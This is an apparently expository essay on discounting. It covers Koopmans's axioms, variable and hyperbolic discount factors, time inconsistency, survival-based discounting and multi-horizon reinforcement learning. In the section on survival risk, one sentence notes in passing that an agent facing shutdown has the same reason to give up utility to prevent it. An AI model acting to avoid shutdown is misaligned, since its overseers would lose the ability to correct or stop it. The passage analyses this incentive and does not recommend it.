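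Ramsey's conjecture can fail when the population grows. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy that new agents keep entering with no initial wealth, while the existing agents take no account of them. In the long run, either only the most patient agents own capital or some less patient agents own it too. The second outcome makes sense because newcomers bring no capital, so if existing owners merely kept their wealth constant, capital per person would fall and its return would rise. The return can stay high enough that the most patient keep accumulating, and it may then be high enough for somewhat less patient agents to do so as well.

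The conjecture can also fail if an agent's patience depends on how much it consumes. In one form due to Epstein and Hynes, which Becker and Boyd discuss, the weight on the whole future is e^(−u), where u measures how well off the agent is now. Richer agents are then less patient, so the most patient agent can stop being the most patient as it gets richer.

### Koopmans's axioms

Economists single out a constant discount factor, despite its extreme consequences, partly because it is convenient and partly because of a set of axioms. Becker and Boyd report that Lucas and Stokey thought convenience was the only good reason to study the additive form. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from preferences between endless trajectories of consumption and asked which simple conditions would make an agent impatient. He used five conditions, and the agent's utilities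 have to be worked out from its preferences.

Continuity means that a slight change in a trajectory changes its value only slightly. Sensitivity means that what happens at the first step sometimes matters, so there must be two trajectories that differ only at that step and that the agent doesn't consider equally good.

The third condition rules out complementarity between present and future. If an agent prefers an apple to a pear today, it must prefer the apple regardless of what it will eat from tomorrow on. Its ranking of possible futures also cannot depend on what it eats today.

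Stationarity is the fourth condition and the most disputed. If two trajectories begin with the same step, dropping that step and moving everything else one step sooner must not change how the agent ranks them. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. Applied repeatedly, the condition requires her to prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 as well.

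Stationarity excludes, for example, the preferences of an agent that gives the next three steps the weights 1, 0.6 and 0.5 and finds nothing afterwards. It values the quick search ⟨6, 2⟩ at 7.2 and the index ⟨3, 6⟩ at 6.6, so it chooses the quick search. If a step with four facts comes before each, the values become 8.6 and 8.8, so it prefers the index. The preference reverses because waiting one step reduces the weight by 40% if the wait starts now, but only by a sixth if it starts at the next step. For an agent that adds up weighted utilities, stationarity requires every step of delay to reduce the weight by the same proportion. Then D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ², and so on, which is exponential discounting.

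The fifth condition is that there is a best and a worst trajectory.

Becker and Boyd explain that continuous preferences that satisfy sensitivity, stationarity and the ban on complementarity have a recursive form, in which the value of a trajectory depends on utility now and on the value of everything after it. The two need not combine by addition, and the implied discount factor can vary with consumption, so these conditions don't guarantee a discounted sum. Koopmans accordingly claimed that his five postulates imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs", rather than for all programs.

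A constant discount factor requires a stronger independence condition. In *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) use one that applies to the first two steps. If an agent prefers one pair of amounts for today and tomorrow to another when the same future follows both, it must keep that preference when a different future follows both. Someone planning a holiday could reasonably violate this. She may prefer packing today and travelling tomorrow to working on both days, but only if she has a hotel for the day after. John Hicks objected to additive utility on similar grounds. He thought that how much someone will give up now to consume more at a later date should depend on what she plans to consume around that date.

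Under this condition, the value of a trajectory is utility now plus δ times the value of the rest, for some positive δ. HET Website gives an informal argument that δ must be below 1. If two trajectories differ only at the first step and we put the same extra step in front of both, they have one more step in common. The difference between them should then seem smaller, which means that a gain matters less when it comes later. But a perfectly patient agent would deny that the difference is any smaller.

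A better argument uses sensitivity and the existence of a best trajectory. By sensitivity, the agent values some improvement at the first step, and we can set that value to 1. Making the same improvement at each of the first n steps adds 1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹. If δ were 1 or more, this sum would be at least n, so it would exceed any bound for large enough n, and no trajectory could be best. So δ must be less than 1, which makes the agent impatient even though none of the axioms is about impatience.

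An agent can avoid this conclusion by giving up sensitivity. If it ranks endless trajectories by their long-run average utility, it treats all steps alike and can still have a best trajectory, but nothing that happens in any finite number of steps affects the ranking. HET Website treats sensitivity as an ethical condition because a planner who ignored it could sacrifice a whole generation without counting the outcome as any worse.

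Koopmans's approach also had a technical flaw. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that he applied his axioms to every possible trajectory, which forces utility to be bounded. If utility has no upper limit, we can choose a trajectory whose utility grows by a factor of 1/δ each step. The terms of the discounted sum are then all equal, and the total is infinite.

Bleichrodt and colleagues remove the need for a limit by restricting which trajectories the agent has to rank. Each trajectory must be as good as some constant one, and a sufficiently remote future must not affect its ranking much. For these trajectories, and under standard conditions such as continuity, they prove that an agent satisfies stationarity and the two-step condition if and only if it maximises a discounted sum with a constant factor. Its preferences between whole trajectories also determine δ uniquely, which choices between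 single finds could not do.

The restriction matters in a growing economy. Suppose consumption grows by 3% per step and δ = 0.98. If utility equals consumption, discounted utility grows by about 0.9% per step, so the sum is infinite. If utility is the square root of consumption, discounted utility shrinks by about 0.5% per step and the sum is finite. The sum is finite only if discounting outpaces the growth of utility, so the limit on that growth is lower for a more patient agent.

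Anyone who uses a constant discount factor is committed to the axioms, but the axioms don't show that people do use one or should. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity "the most critical empirical condition" in the model, and evidence that people violate it has led economists to other discount functions. Webb, who derives constant discounting from a condition he calls time tradeoff consistency, notes that public institutions in the United States use constant rates, while various European institutions use declining ones.

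Irving Fisher objected that time preference should depend on how much a person consumes and how that consumption is spread over time. Under a constant discount factor δ, anyone whose consumption is the same at every step will give up a little now if she gets more than 1/δ times as much at the next step, whether she is starving or rich.

### A discount factor that varies with state and action

Koopmans's postulates covered trajectories without risk. Epstein (1983) extended them to uncertain outcomes, and Pitis later asked what they should look like for an artificial agent acting in an uncertain environment. In the standard model, each action in each state earns a reward, and the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards with one fixed discount factor. Pitis argues that this model is too narrow, and illustrates this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever.

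The cliff has a high, a middle and a low path. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever is worth 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path and 100 on the low path. From the middle path, jumping at once is worth 80 and waiting one step first is worth 70. From the high path, jumping twice without delay is worth 70 and waiting one step first is worth 60.

No fixed δ below 1 can produce these values if the reward depends only on the path and the move. Waiting one step on the middle path and then jumping is worth 70, which would equal one step's reward plus δ times 80, so each step there would earn 70 − 80δ. By the same calculation, each step on the high path would earn 60 − 70δ. The middle path would then earn 10(1 − δ) more per step, so staying on it forever should be worth more than staying on the high path forever. But the agent values the high path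 at 50 and the middle path at 0.

A discount factor that varies between paths can produce the required values. Suppose a step on the high path earns 25 and multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.5, while a step on the middle path earns 0 and multiplies the rest by 0.875. Staying high is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, staying in the middle is worth 0, and the two delayed jumps are worth 60 and 70. Pitis chose these numbers to make the point and doesn't explain why an agent would have them. The example shows that such preferences are possible and break none of Pitis's axioms, but not that a useful agent would need them.

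The list has seven axioms, which apply to plans paired with the state in which the agent begins them. The first four are the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between plans that differ only in situations that can't arise. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank future plans the same way just before and just after it acts. The seventh says that the longer the agent follows one plan before switching to another, the closer the value gets to that of never switching. Pitis also assumes that preferences don't depend on the date or on how the agent reached its present state.

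The variable discount factor comes from dynamic consistency. The agent ranks the same plans in the same order before and after the action, both times by expected utility. Two expected-utility scales that always agree on order can differ only in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The value before the action is therefore a constant, which is the reward, plus the expected value after it multiplied by a positive number, which is the discount factor. The argument treats each state and action separately, so the discount factor can vary between them. Pitis also doesn't assume anything like the two-step condition, which would limit how much today's choice can change the importance of the future.

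The discount factor can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. In a variant of the cliff example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path has a 50% chance of slipping down to the middle. Each attempt earns 25 and has a factor of 1.2. If the agent heads for the low path as soon as it slips, the value U of this plan satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The value is finite because the agent is practically certain to slip eventually.

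Meyer, and later Epstein, derived the same formula but concluded that the factor can't exceed 1. They assumed that every trajectory has a utility, even one that repeats a single action forever, and that these utilities are bounded. With a factor above 1, the utility of enough repetitions would exceed any bound. Pitis replies that an agent needn't have preferences about trajectories that can't occur, just as a chess program needn't evaluate a game in which someone plays the same pawn move over and over. This seems right for the slipping agent, whose chance of staying on the high path forever is zero. Epstein and Meyer's objection would still apply to an agent that could repeat the action forever.

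Pitis proves a result that partly supports the view that a fixed discount factor is good enough in practice. For any fixed δ with 0 ≤ δ < 1, exactly one assignment of rewards keeps the best plan optimal and preserves the value of every action when it is followed by that plan. With δ = 0, for example, the reward for an action would be the whole value of taking it and then acting optimally, so an agent that cared only about the current step would behave like a patient one. If we see only an agent's optimal behaviour and don't know its rewards, we therefore can't tell how patient it is.

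Problems arise when an agent doesn't find the best plan. Suppose an agent on the high path knows that it can jump to the middle path but hasn't discovered the jump from there to the low one. By the original values it should stay, because staying forever is worth 50, while jumping to the middle path and remaining there is worth −2. With δ fixed at 0.9 and the rewards adjusted to match, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −20, so the agent jumps. Pitis left the question of whether variable discount factors help in practice to later work. Researchers have continued to develop them for learning programs, for example in *AdaGamma* (2026), where the discount depends on the agent's state.

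## Discount rates that change with delay, and plans that get reversed

Many people seem to mind the first day of waiting much more than the thirty-first, which a constant discount factor can't describe. Psychologists and economists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, which gives utility at delay D the weight 1/(1 + κD). A higher κ (kappa) makes the weight fall faster.

### How a reversal happens

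Suppose κ is 1 per day, so the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the agent can have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, it compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10. If it can have 10 units in 30 days or 15 in 31 days, it compares 10/31 (about 0.32) with 15/32 (about 0.47) and plans to wait for the 15. On day 30 the choice is between 10 that day and 15 the next, so the agent takes the 10, even though it has learned nothing new. It prefers the 15 until day 29, when the two options tie at 5 each.

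No single number measures this agent's patience. It discounts the first day of waiting by 50%, so it will wait from today until tomorrow only for a gain ratio above 2. It discounts the thirty-first day by about 3%, so a ratio above about 1.03 is enough to make it wait from day 30 until day 31. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs 1.11 in both cases, so it is more patient than the first agent about tomorrow and less patient about next month. Quah and Strulovici's ordering does not rank the two agents.

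Economists often use a simpler version of hyperbolic discounting, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Utility now has weight 1, and utility at any later delay D has weight βδᴰ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. All delayed utility takes the same one-off cut, β, and beyond that the discount rate is constant. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, 15 units tomorrow are worth 8.91 now, so the agent takes 10 today instead. But when choosing between day 30 and day 31, it prefers the later reward if that reward is more than about 1.01 times as large. As *It will be worth it, in the end* explains, both forms predict the same kind of reversal, although in the quasi-hyperbolic form it happens only once the earlier reward is immediate. The length of a timestep matters a great deal, because an agent that acts once a second applies the whole cut after one second.

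### Strotz's result

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who picks the best spending plan today will still follow it later if everything turns out as expected. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. A person might weigh drinking champagne next September 26 by how far away the date is, or by the fact that it is his birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as the date approaches.

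He showed that a person whose discounting depends on how far away a date is will, in general, keep to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate. In 1956, she divides her spending between 1957 and 1958 using the ratio of the weight at a delay of two years to the weight at one year. In 1957, she divides it again using the ratio of the weight at one year to the weight at zero. She keeps to the plan only if the two ratios are equal, and the same must hold for every other pair of years. With κ = 1 per year, the ratios are 2/3 and 1/2, so she moves some spending from 1958 to 1957.

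### Naive, foresighted and bound agents

An agent that discounts in this way can choose the plan that looks best at each moment and assume that it will stick to that plan. Strotz calls such a person a "spendthrift". The agent can instead foresee its reversals and choose the best plan among those it will follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Or it can bind itself by removing its later options or attaching a penalty to them. Later work, such as *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015), labels the three agents naive, sophisticated and pre-committed.

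Suppose the agent with κ = 1 can collect a single prize, worth 11 units today, 20 tomorrow or 36 the day after. Today it values these at 11, 10 and 12. If it is naive, it turns down the 11 and plans to wait two days, but tomorrow it will value the 36 at only 18 and take the 20 instead. If it foresees this, it compares the 11 with the 20, which it values at 10 today, and takes the 11. If it can commit today to waiting two days, it does so and gets the 36.

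Now suppose the agent must do a chore, which means losing 11 units of utility if it does the chore today, 20 if tomorrow or 36 if the day after. Today it prefers to do the chore tomorrow, because it discounts the loss of 20 to 10. The naive agent therefore waits. The next day it discounts the loss of 36 to 18, which is less than 20, so it waits again and ends up losing 36.

| Agent | Prize | Chore |
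|---|---|---|
| Naive | takes 20 tomorrow | pays 36 on the last day |
| Foresees its reversals | takes 11 today | pays 11 today |
| Binds itself | waits for 36 | pays 20 tomorrow |

Foresight therefore makes the agent give up less for the prize and more for the chore. Someone who saw only the agents' choices about the prize would think the foresighted agent was the least patient of the three, even though all three have the same discount function.

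In both cases the agent would give up as much as 1 unit today to bind itself. If it were naive, it would give up nothing, because it would expect to follow its plan anyway. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, though he could have used the interest. He also mentions Christmas savings clubs and joining the army as ways people bind themselves. He thought people don't do this more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they value keeping their options open.

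*Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026), a systematic review of biases in decisions over time, found that commitment devices were the remedy researchers reported most often for overvaluing immediate rewards. People who use them are more likely to stick to plans such as saving money or quitting smoking. A waiting period between hearing about the options and choosing can work better, perhaps because people still have to resist the temptation while making a commitment.

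To carry out a hyperbolic plan, an artificial agent also has to keep track of time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that an agent whose action depends only on its current state can't take $1 immediately at the start rather than wait one step for $1.10, and then choose to wait when it faces the same choice at step 365.

### How much a naive agent can lose

The naive agent in the prize example still gets something, but *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a case where it gets nothing. At each step the agent can stop and collect a reward, or carry on. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. It always plans to stop at the next step, where the reward is larger, so it never stops. An agent with δ = 0.9 values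 the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it stops at the third step and gets 3/4.

Foresight solves this problem but creates another. If the agent expects to stop at the next step, it should carry on now. If it expects to carry on, it should stop now, because it gives no weight to rewards further away. Stopping at odd steps and stopping at even steps are therefore both self-consistent policies, but the first gives the agent 1/2 and the second gives it 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and prove under mild conditions that there is always at least one policy from which no player wants to deviate. There can be several such policies with different payoffs, which they see as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

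*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulated a similar case. At each of 200 steps, an agent could collect 4 units or forgo them, and forgoing them six times in a row earned it 1,000. With one setting of κ, the hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the 4 units now and begin forgoing them at the next step. It never began, and finished with 792 units out of a possible 33,000. Agents with constant discount factors always followed their plans. The simulated agents became more far-sighted as κ rose, which contradicts the paper's formula, so the pattern of procrastination is more informative than the value of κ at which it appeared.

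A trader can also exploit a naive agent's reversals. Suppose the agent with κ = 1 owns a claim to 10 units on day 30, and the trader owns a claim to 15 units on day 31. On day 0 the agent values the trader's claim at 0.47 and its own at 0.32, so it pays 0.1 to swap. On day 30 the trader offers to swap back for a fee of 2. The agent now values 15 units tomorrow at 7.5, and 10 units today minus the fee at 8, so it accepts. Each side has its original claim back, but the agent has lost 0.1 on day 0 and 2 on day 30 and gained nothing on any other day, so it is worse off whatever weights we give to the days.

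A Dutch book is a set of trades that guarantees a loss. An agent with a constant discount factor is safe from this one, because if it pays for the later claim on day 0, it won't pay to get rid of it on day 30. An agent that foresees it would swap back is also safe, because it refuses the first trade unless it can make the new claim impossible to sell. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* likewise finds that agents who adopt only plans they won't revise can be less vulnerable to Dutch books.

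### Discount functions that never cause reversals

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) observes that almost every kind of discounting other than the standard exponential kind leads to inconsistent preferences. The claim holds when the weight on future utility depends only on delay. But Lattimore and Hutter let the discount function change with the agent's age, and found many more ways to discount consistently.

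Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to utility at date t. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem is that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

In other words, the weights on the remaining dates can all shrink or grow together as the agent ages, but their ratios can't change.

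To prove one direction, suppose we multiply all the weights by the same positive number. This multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights on two dates changes as the agent ages. At age 1, date 10 might count for twice as much as date 11, and at age 10 for only 1.2 times as much. If we offer the agent 1 unit at date 10 or 1.5 units at date 11, it plans at age 1 to take the 1 unit, but at age 10 it chooses to wait for the 1.5.

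Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If weights depend only on delay, then at age 2 the agent gives date t + 1 the weight it gave date t at age 1. For the agent to be consistent, this weight must also equal α₂ times the weight it gave date t + 1 at age 1. Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by α₂, so the discount factor is constant at 1/α₂.

If an agent's weights depend on the date, discounting won't make it reverse its plans, whatever the weights are, as long as it keeps the same list throughout its life. Consider an agent that permanently assigns the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to days 0, 1, 2 and so on. On day 0 it makes the same choices as the hyperbolic agent, taking 10 today over 15 tomorrow but planning to pass up 10 on day 30 for 15 on day 31. On day 30, the weights on days 30 and 31 are still 1/31 and 1/32, so it still prefers the 15 and waits. The agent has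 become more patient, as it expected, because tomorrow's weight relative to today's has risen from 0.5 on day 0 to 0.97 on day 30.

This consistency depends on the agent's clock not being reset. If someone resets it on day 30, the weights on that day and the next become 1 and 1/2, and the agent takes the 10.

For the same reason, an agent with a fixed horizon is inconsistent. If it always weights the next 1,000 steps equally, then at every step it starts to value a date it previously ignored. An agent with a fixed lifetime, which weights all dates up to step 1,000 equally and ignores everything afterwards, is consistent.

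Small departures from the theorem's condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from changing plans, judged by the agent's first discount function, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights from one age to the next. Therefore, neither rounding errors in a constant discount factor nor cutting off the agent's planning at a large enough depth can cause serious reversals.

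### A horizon that grows with age

Under a constant discount factor, an agent's effective horizon is the same at every age. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that for every fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. If the weight on each reward depends only on the date it arrives, the horizon can grow as the agent ages without causing it to reverse its plans.

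One of Hutter's examples gives date k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). The weights from date k onwards add up to 1/k, because all the other terms cancel. Dividing this sum by the weight on date k gives the effective horizon, k + 1.

| Age k | Effective horizon | Smallest gain ratio for waiting one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps | 3 |
| 10 | 11 steps | 1.2 |
| 100 | 101 steps | 1.02 |

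At any age k, half of the agent's remaining weight falls on the next k steps. Hutter finds this appealing because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance, and he suggests that people aged k years may not usually plan more than about k years ahead either. More generally, this horizon grows in proportion to age if the weight on date k is k raised to a power below −1. At −1, the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, which makes the value of many endless trajectories infinite.

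A consistent agent need not become more far-sighted over time. If its lifetime is fixed, its horizon shrinks by one at every step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on learning agents to date-based weights, and notes that the horizon stays bounded if these weights fall faster than under some constant discount factor.

### Evidence from people and animals

Lattimore and Hutter take their example of a human reversal from a 1994 study by Green, Fristoe and Myerson. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Researchers often ask for both choices in one sitting, but those answers can't show that anyone would abandon a plan. The agent with date-based weights would give the same answers on day 0 and then wait for the larger reward. To observe a reversal, researchers have to ask the same person again when the earlier reward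 is due.

Even asking people in advance and again later may not be enough to show time inconsistency, because they can receive new information in between. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* analyses studies of this kind. For a common class of preferences, the answers rule out time consistency only if the second ranking of some pair of options is always the opposite of the first. Researchers rarely see this pattern.

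There is nonetheless a lot of evidence that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, a tendency called present bias. Gülüm Taş and colleagues searched for empirical studies of it in late 2023 and found 78. Present-biased people tend to quit smoking later and after more failed attempts, are more likely to borrow too much, and are less likely to buy energy-efficient appliances. Many of these findings are correlations, so they don't show how much of the behaviour present bias causes.

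*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). If δ is close to 1, someone with β = 0.938 reverses a choice only when the later sum is less than about 7% larger than the earlier one. With β = 0.75, the later reward can be up to a third larger. Neither person would take 10 today over 15 tomorrow, so the agent with κ = 1 is much more extreme than the average person in these studies.

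In a typical animal experiment, a rat chooses between a lever that delivers one food pellet immediately and a lever that delivers two after three seconds. According to *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, hyperbolic curves fit such choices better than exponential ones. This fit is only indirect evidence of reversals, and an animal could produce a hyperbolic curve without discounting. If it maximises food per unit of time, and each trial takes a fixed time T in addition to the delay D, then a reward of size A is worth A/(T + D). This equals A/T multiplied by 1/(1 + D/T), so the curve is exactly hyperbolic with κ = 1/T. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in most of these experiments the animals earn much less food per unit of time than they could.

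Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) argue in *Complexity and Time* that the hyperbolic pattern in people's choices about money comes from mistakes, because delayed payments are hard to evaluate. The pattern was stronger among people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complex. Almost the same pattern appeared in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. This is strong evidence against reading a discount function directly from such choices. It has less bearing on choices about food or effort, which the experiments didn't cover.

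Someone may also have a good reason to want a reward more on one day than another. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) discusses Richard Thaler's observation that most people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. If they value an apple more today than they expect to on other days, they can make both choices without later reversing their plan. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that discounting that varies at random can also produce this pattern. So can a constant but unknown risk of not surviving to collect the reward, even in an agent with no pure time preference.

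## Discounting as doubt about survival, and patience told apart from attitude to risk

An agent with no pure time preference can still choose as an impatient one would, because it may not live to enjoy what it waits for. Suppose it survives from each step to the next with probability 0.9 and gets no utility once it is dead. Its chance of being alive two steps from now is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a unit of utility at that step adds only 0.81 to its expected utility. Economists' standard way to model this comes from Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), which weights utility at each date by the probability of being alive then. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* treats the problem in discrete steps and uses no discounting beyond these probabilities.

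### The same choices for different reasons

If the probability of surviving each step is s, an agent that doesn't discount values a fixed trajectory at

u₀ + su₁ + s²u₂ + …

This is the formula for constant discounting with s in place of δ. An agent with δ = 1 and s = 0.9 ranks all fixed trajectories exactly as an agent with δ = 0.9 that is certain to survive. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that this also holds in an uncertain environment, where any policy has the same expected value under either description as long as the agent's actions don't affect its chance of survival. If an agent is both impatient and mortal, with δ = 0.96 and s = 0.9375, the product is again 0.9, and you can't tell from its choices between fixed trajectories how much of the discounting is due to impatience.

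The agents start to differ when they can lower the risk. Suppose each gets 1 unit of utility per step for as long as it lives, which is worth 10 to all three. If the undiscounting agent raises its survival probability from 0.9 to 0.95, its expected utility doubles to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. It would give up anything less than half its utility at every step for this protection, or go without utility for up to six steps while building it. The pure discounter would give up nothing, because it has no risk to lower. For the mixed agent, removing the risk altogether would raise the value from 10 to 25. How much utility an agent will give up for safety therefore helps to show how much of its discounting is impatience. If the danger is that someone will shut the agent down, it can have the same reason to give up utility to prevent that.

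The zero point of the utility scale also starts to matter when the agent can change its survival probability s. As long as s is fixed, adding a constant to utility at every step doesn't change how the agent ranks trajectories. But an agent that gets −1 per step expects a total of −10 if s = 0.9 and only −2 if s = 0.5, so it would prefer a shorter life. If some actions are more dangerous than others, the effective discount factor varies with state and action, as in Pitis's model, though that model also allows factors above 1, which can't be survival probabilities.

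### An unknown risk

Now suppose the agent doesn't know its probability of surviving each step. It thinks 0.99 and 0.5 are equally likely, and that the true value stays constant. Its chance of being alive after n steps is ½(0.99ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ), which is the weight it gives to utility at that delay.

| Steps survived | Weight at that delay | Probability that s is 0.99 | Chance of surviving the next step |
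|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.66 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.80 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.491 | 0.97 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The last column is also the factor by which the weight is multiplied over the next step. It rises from 0.745 towards 0.99 because surviving is evidence that the agent's risk is low. An agent with s = 0.5 will probably die within a few steps, so one that is still alive after five can be fairly sure that it has the lower risk. The discount rate therefore falls with delay, even though either risk alone would produce a constant rate.

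Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this idea to explain the hyperbolic pattern in people's choices. A hazard rate λ is the risk of losing the reward per unit of time, and if λ is constant, the chance that the reward survives until time t is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, so that low rates are the most likely and very high rates are possible but improbable. Averaging over these beliefs gives

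∫ (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + κt),

which is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. Other beliefs produce other shapes. If the agent thinks that every hazard rate from 0 to κ is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−κt))/(κt), and if it knows the rate, the weight is exponential. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account leaves out any dislike of waiting as such. On this account, someone who was certain to get the reward would not discount it at all.

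This explains why discount rates fall with delay, but not why anyone would reverse a plan. Fedus and colleagues point out that doubt about a stranger's promise could lead someone to take a million dollars today over 1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer the 1.1 million if both dates were 365 days later. But if the offer still stands on day 365, the stranger has kept the promise for a year, so the person has much less reason to take the million than at the start. In general, as the doubtful agent survives, its weights on all remaining dates grow in the same proportion, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. The agent reverses its plan only if it forgets what it has survived or if the risk itself changes.

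Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied the same mathematics to disagreement about public policy. He asked 2,160 economists what discount rate to use, and their answers varied widely. He showed that even if every one of them believes in a constant rate, the effective rate for society should decline over time. Suppose half favour 1% a year and half favour 7%. Averaging the weights they give to a benefit one year away implies a rate of about 3.9%. For a benefit a century away, the 7% group's weight is nearly zero, so the average comes almost entirely from the 1% group and the implied rate is only 1.7%. The benefit then counts about nine times as much as it would at a constant 4%.

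In Weitzman's case, unlike the agent's, a planner's choices may be inconsistent over time. The agent's discount rate falls because the agent learns from surviving, but a century might not settle the disagreement about how much future people should count. If half of the economists still favour 7% in a hundred years, a planner who averages their weights afresh will start again at 3.9%, and may cancel a project that today's planner approved.

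### Learning over many horizons

In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Most of them estimate the value of a situation from the value of the next one, multiplied by a fixed factor γ. This method doesn't work directly for hyperbolic discounting, because hyperbolic weights don't shrink by a fixed ratio at each step. But the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic, so a program can learn many values at once, each with its own fixed factor, and combine them. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* did this with 200 simple learners whose factors were spread evenly, and found that together they discounted almost exactly hyperbolically. When more of the learners had high factors, the group discounted more slowly.

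Fedus and colleagues built the same idea into a single neural network and tested it first in a small environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, and walks until it reaches the end or dies. The hazard rate, which the agent can't observe, varies between attempts and averages 0.05 per step. They trained the agent with hyperbolic weights and no risk of dying, then tested it with that risk and no discounting. Its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single constant discount factor.

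One of those agents, with γ = 0.975, still chose the best path, because its errors happened not to change which path it ranked first. But it would choose wrongly if it had only the one-step path and a path of 100 steps with a reward of 10. The longer path is worth 10/(1 + 0.05 × 100), or 1.67 on average, and the agent values it at 0.80. It values the one-step path at 0.98, when the true figure is 0.95.

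The advantage of hyperbolic weights depends on the agent having roughly correct beliefs about the risk. When the true hazard rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, close to the 0.266 of the agent with γ = 0.975.

Fedus and colleagues then moved to Atari video games, where their agent beat Rainbow, a strong existing program, on 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built another version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single constant factor. It did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning over several horizons at once, which gives the network more to learn from, rather than from acting on hyperbolic weights. This fits their analysis that hyperbolic discounting should help only where the risk is uncertain and larger rewards take longer to reach. Atari games are stable and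 repetitive, so an agent faces little uncertainty about risk.

### Prizes with uncertain dates

Discounting also commits an agent to an attitude to risk about timing, even when it is sure to get the prize. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 can either have a prize at step 10 for certain or take an even chance of getting it at step 1 or step 19, which has the same average date. The certain date is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35 of the prize, and the gamble is worth ½(0.9 + 0.9¹⁹), or 0.52. Getting the prize nine steps sooner adds 0.55, while getting it nine steps later subtracts only 0.21, because each step of delay removes a tenth of a value that has already shrunk. The agent would even take the gamble over certain delivery at step 7.

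Economists call such gambles time lotteries. An agent that discounts at a constant rate always prefers the uncertain date to a certain one with the same average, and so does a hyperbolic discounter. Both do so because each further step of delay reduces the weight on the prize by less than the step before. The shape of the utility function doesn't matter, since the prize is the same in every case. A perfectly patient agent that is sure to survive is indifferent between the uncertain date and the certain one.

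If discounting stands for the risk of dying, this preference for uncertain dates makes sense, because the gamble gives the agent a better chance of living to collect the prize. With δ = 1 and s = 0.9, that chance is 52% if the agent gambles and 35% if it doesn't.

The agent with δ = 0.9 is risk-averse, however, when the uncertainty is about how long a stream of utility will last. One unit per step for exactly ten steps is worth 6.5 to it, but an even chance of one step or nineteen is worth only 4.8, because the extra steps come late and are heavily discounted. Discounting alone can therefore make an agent seek risk about when it gets a prize and avoid risk about how long it lives.

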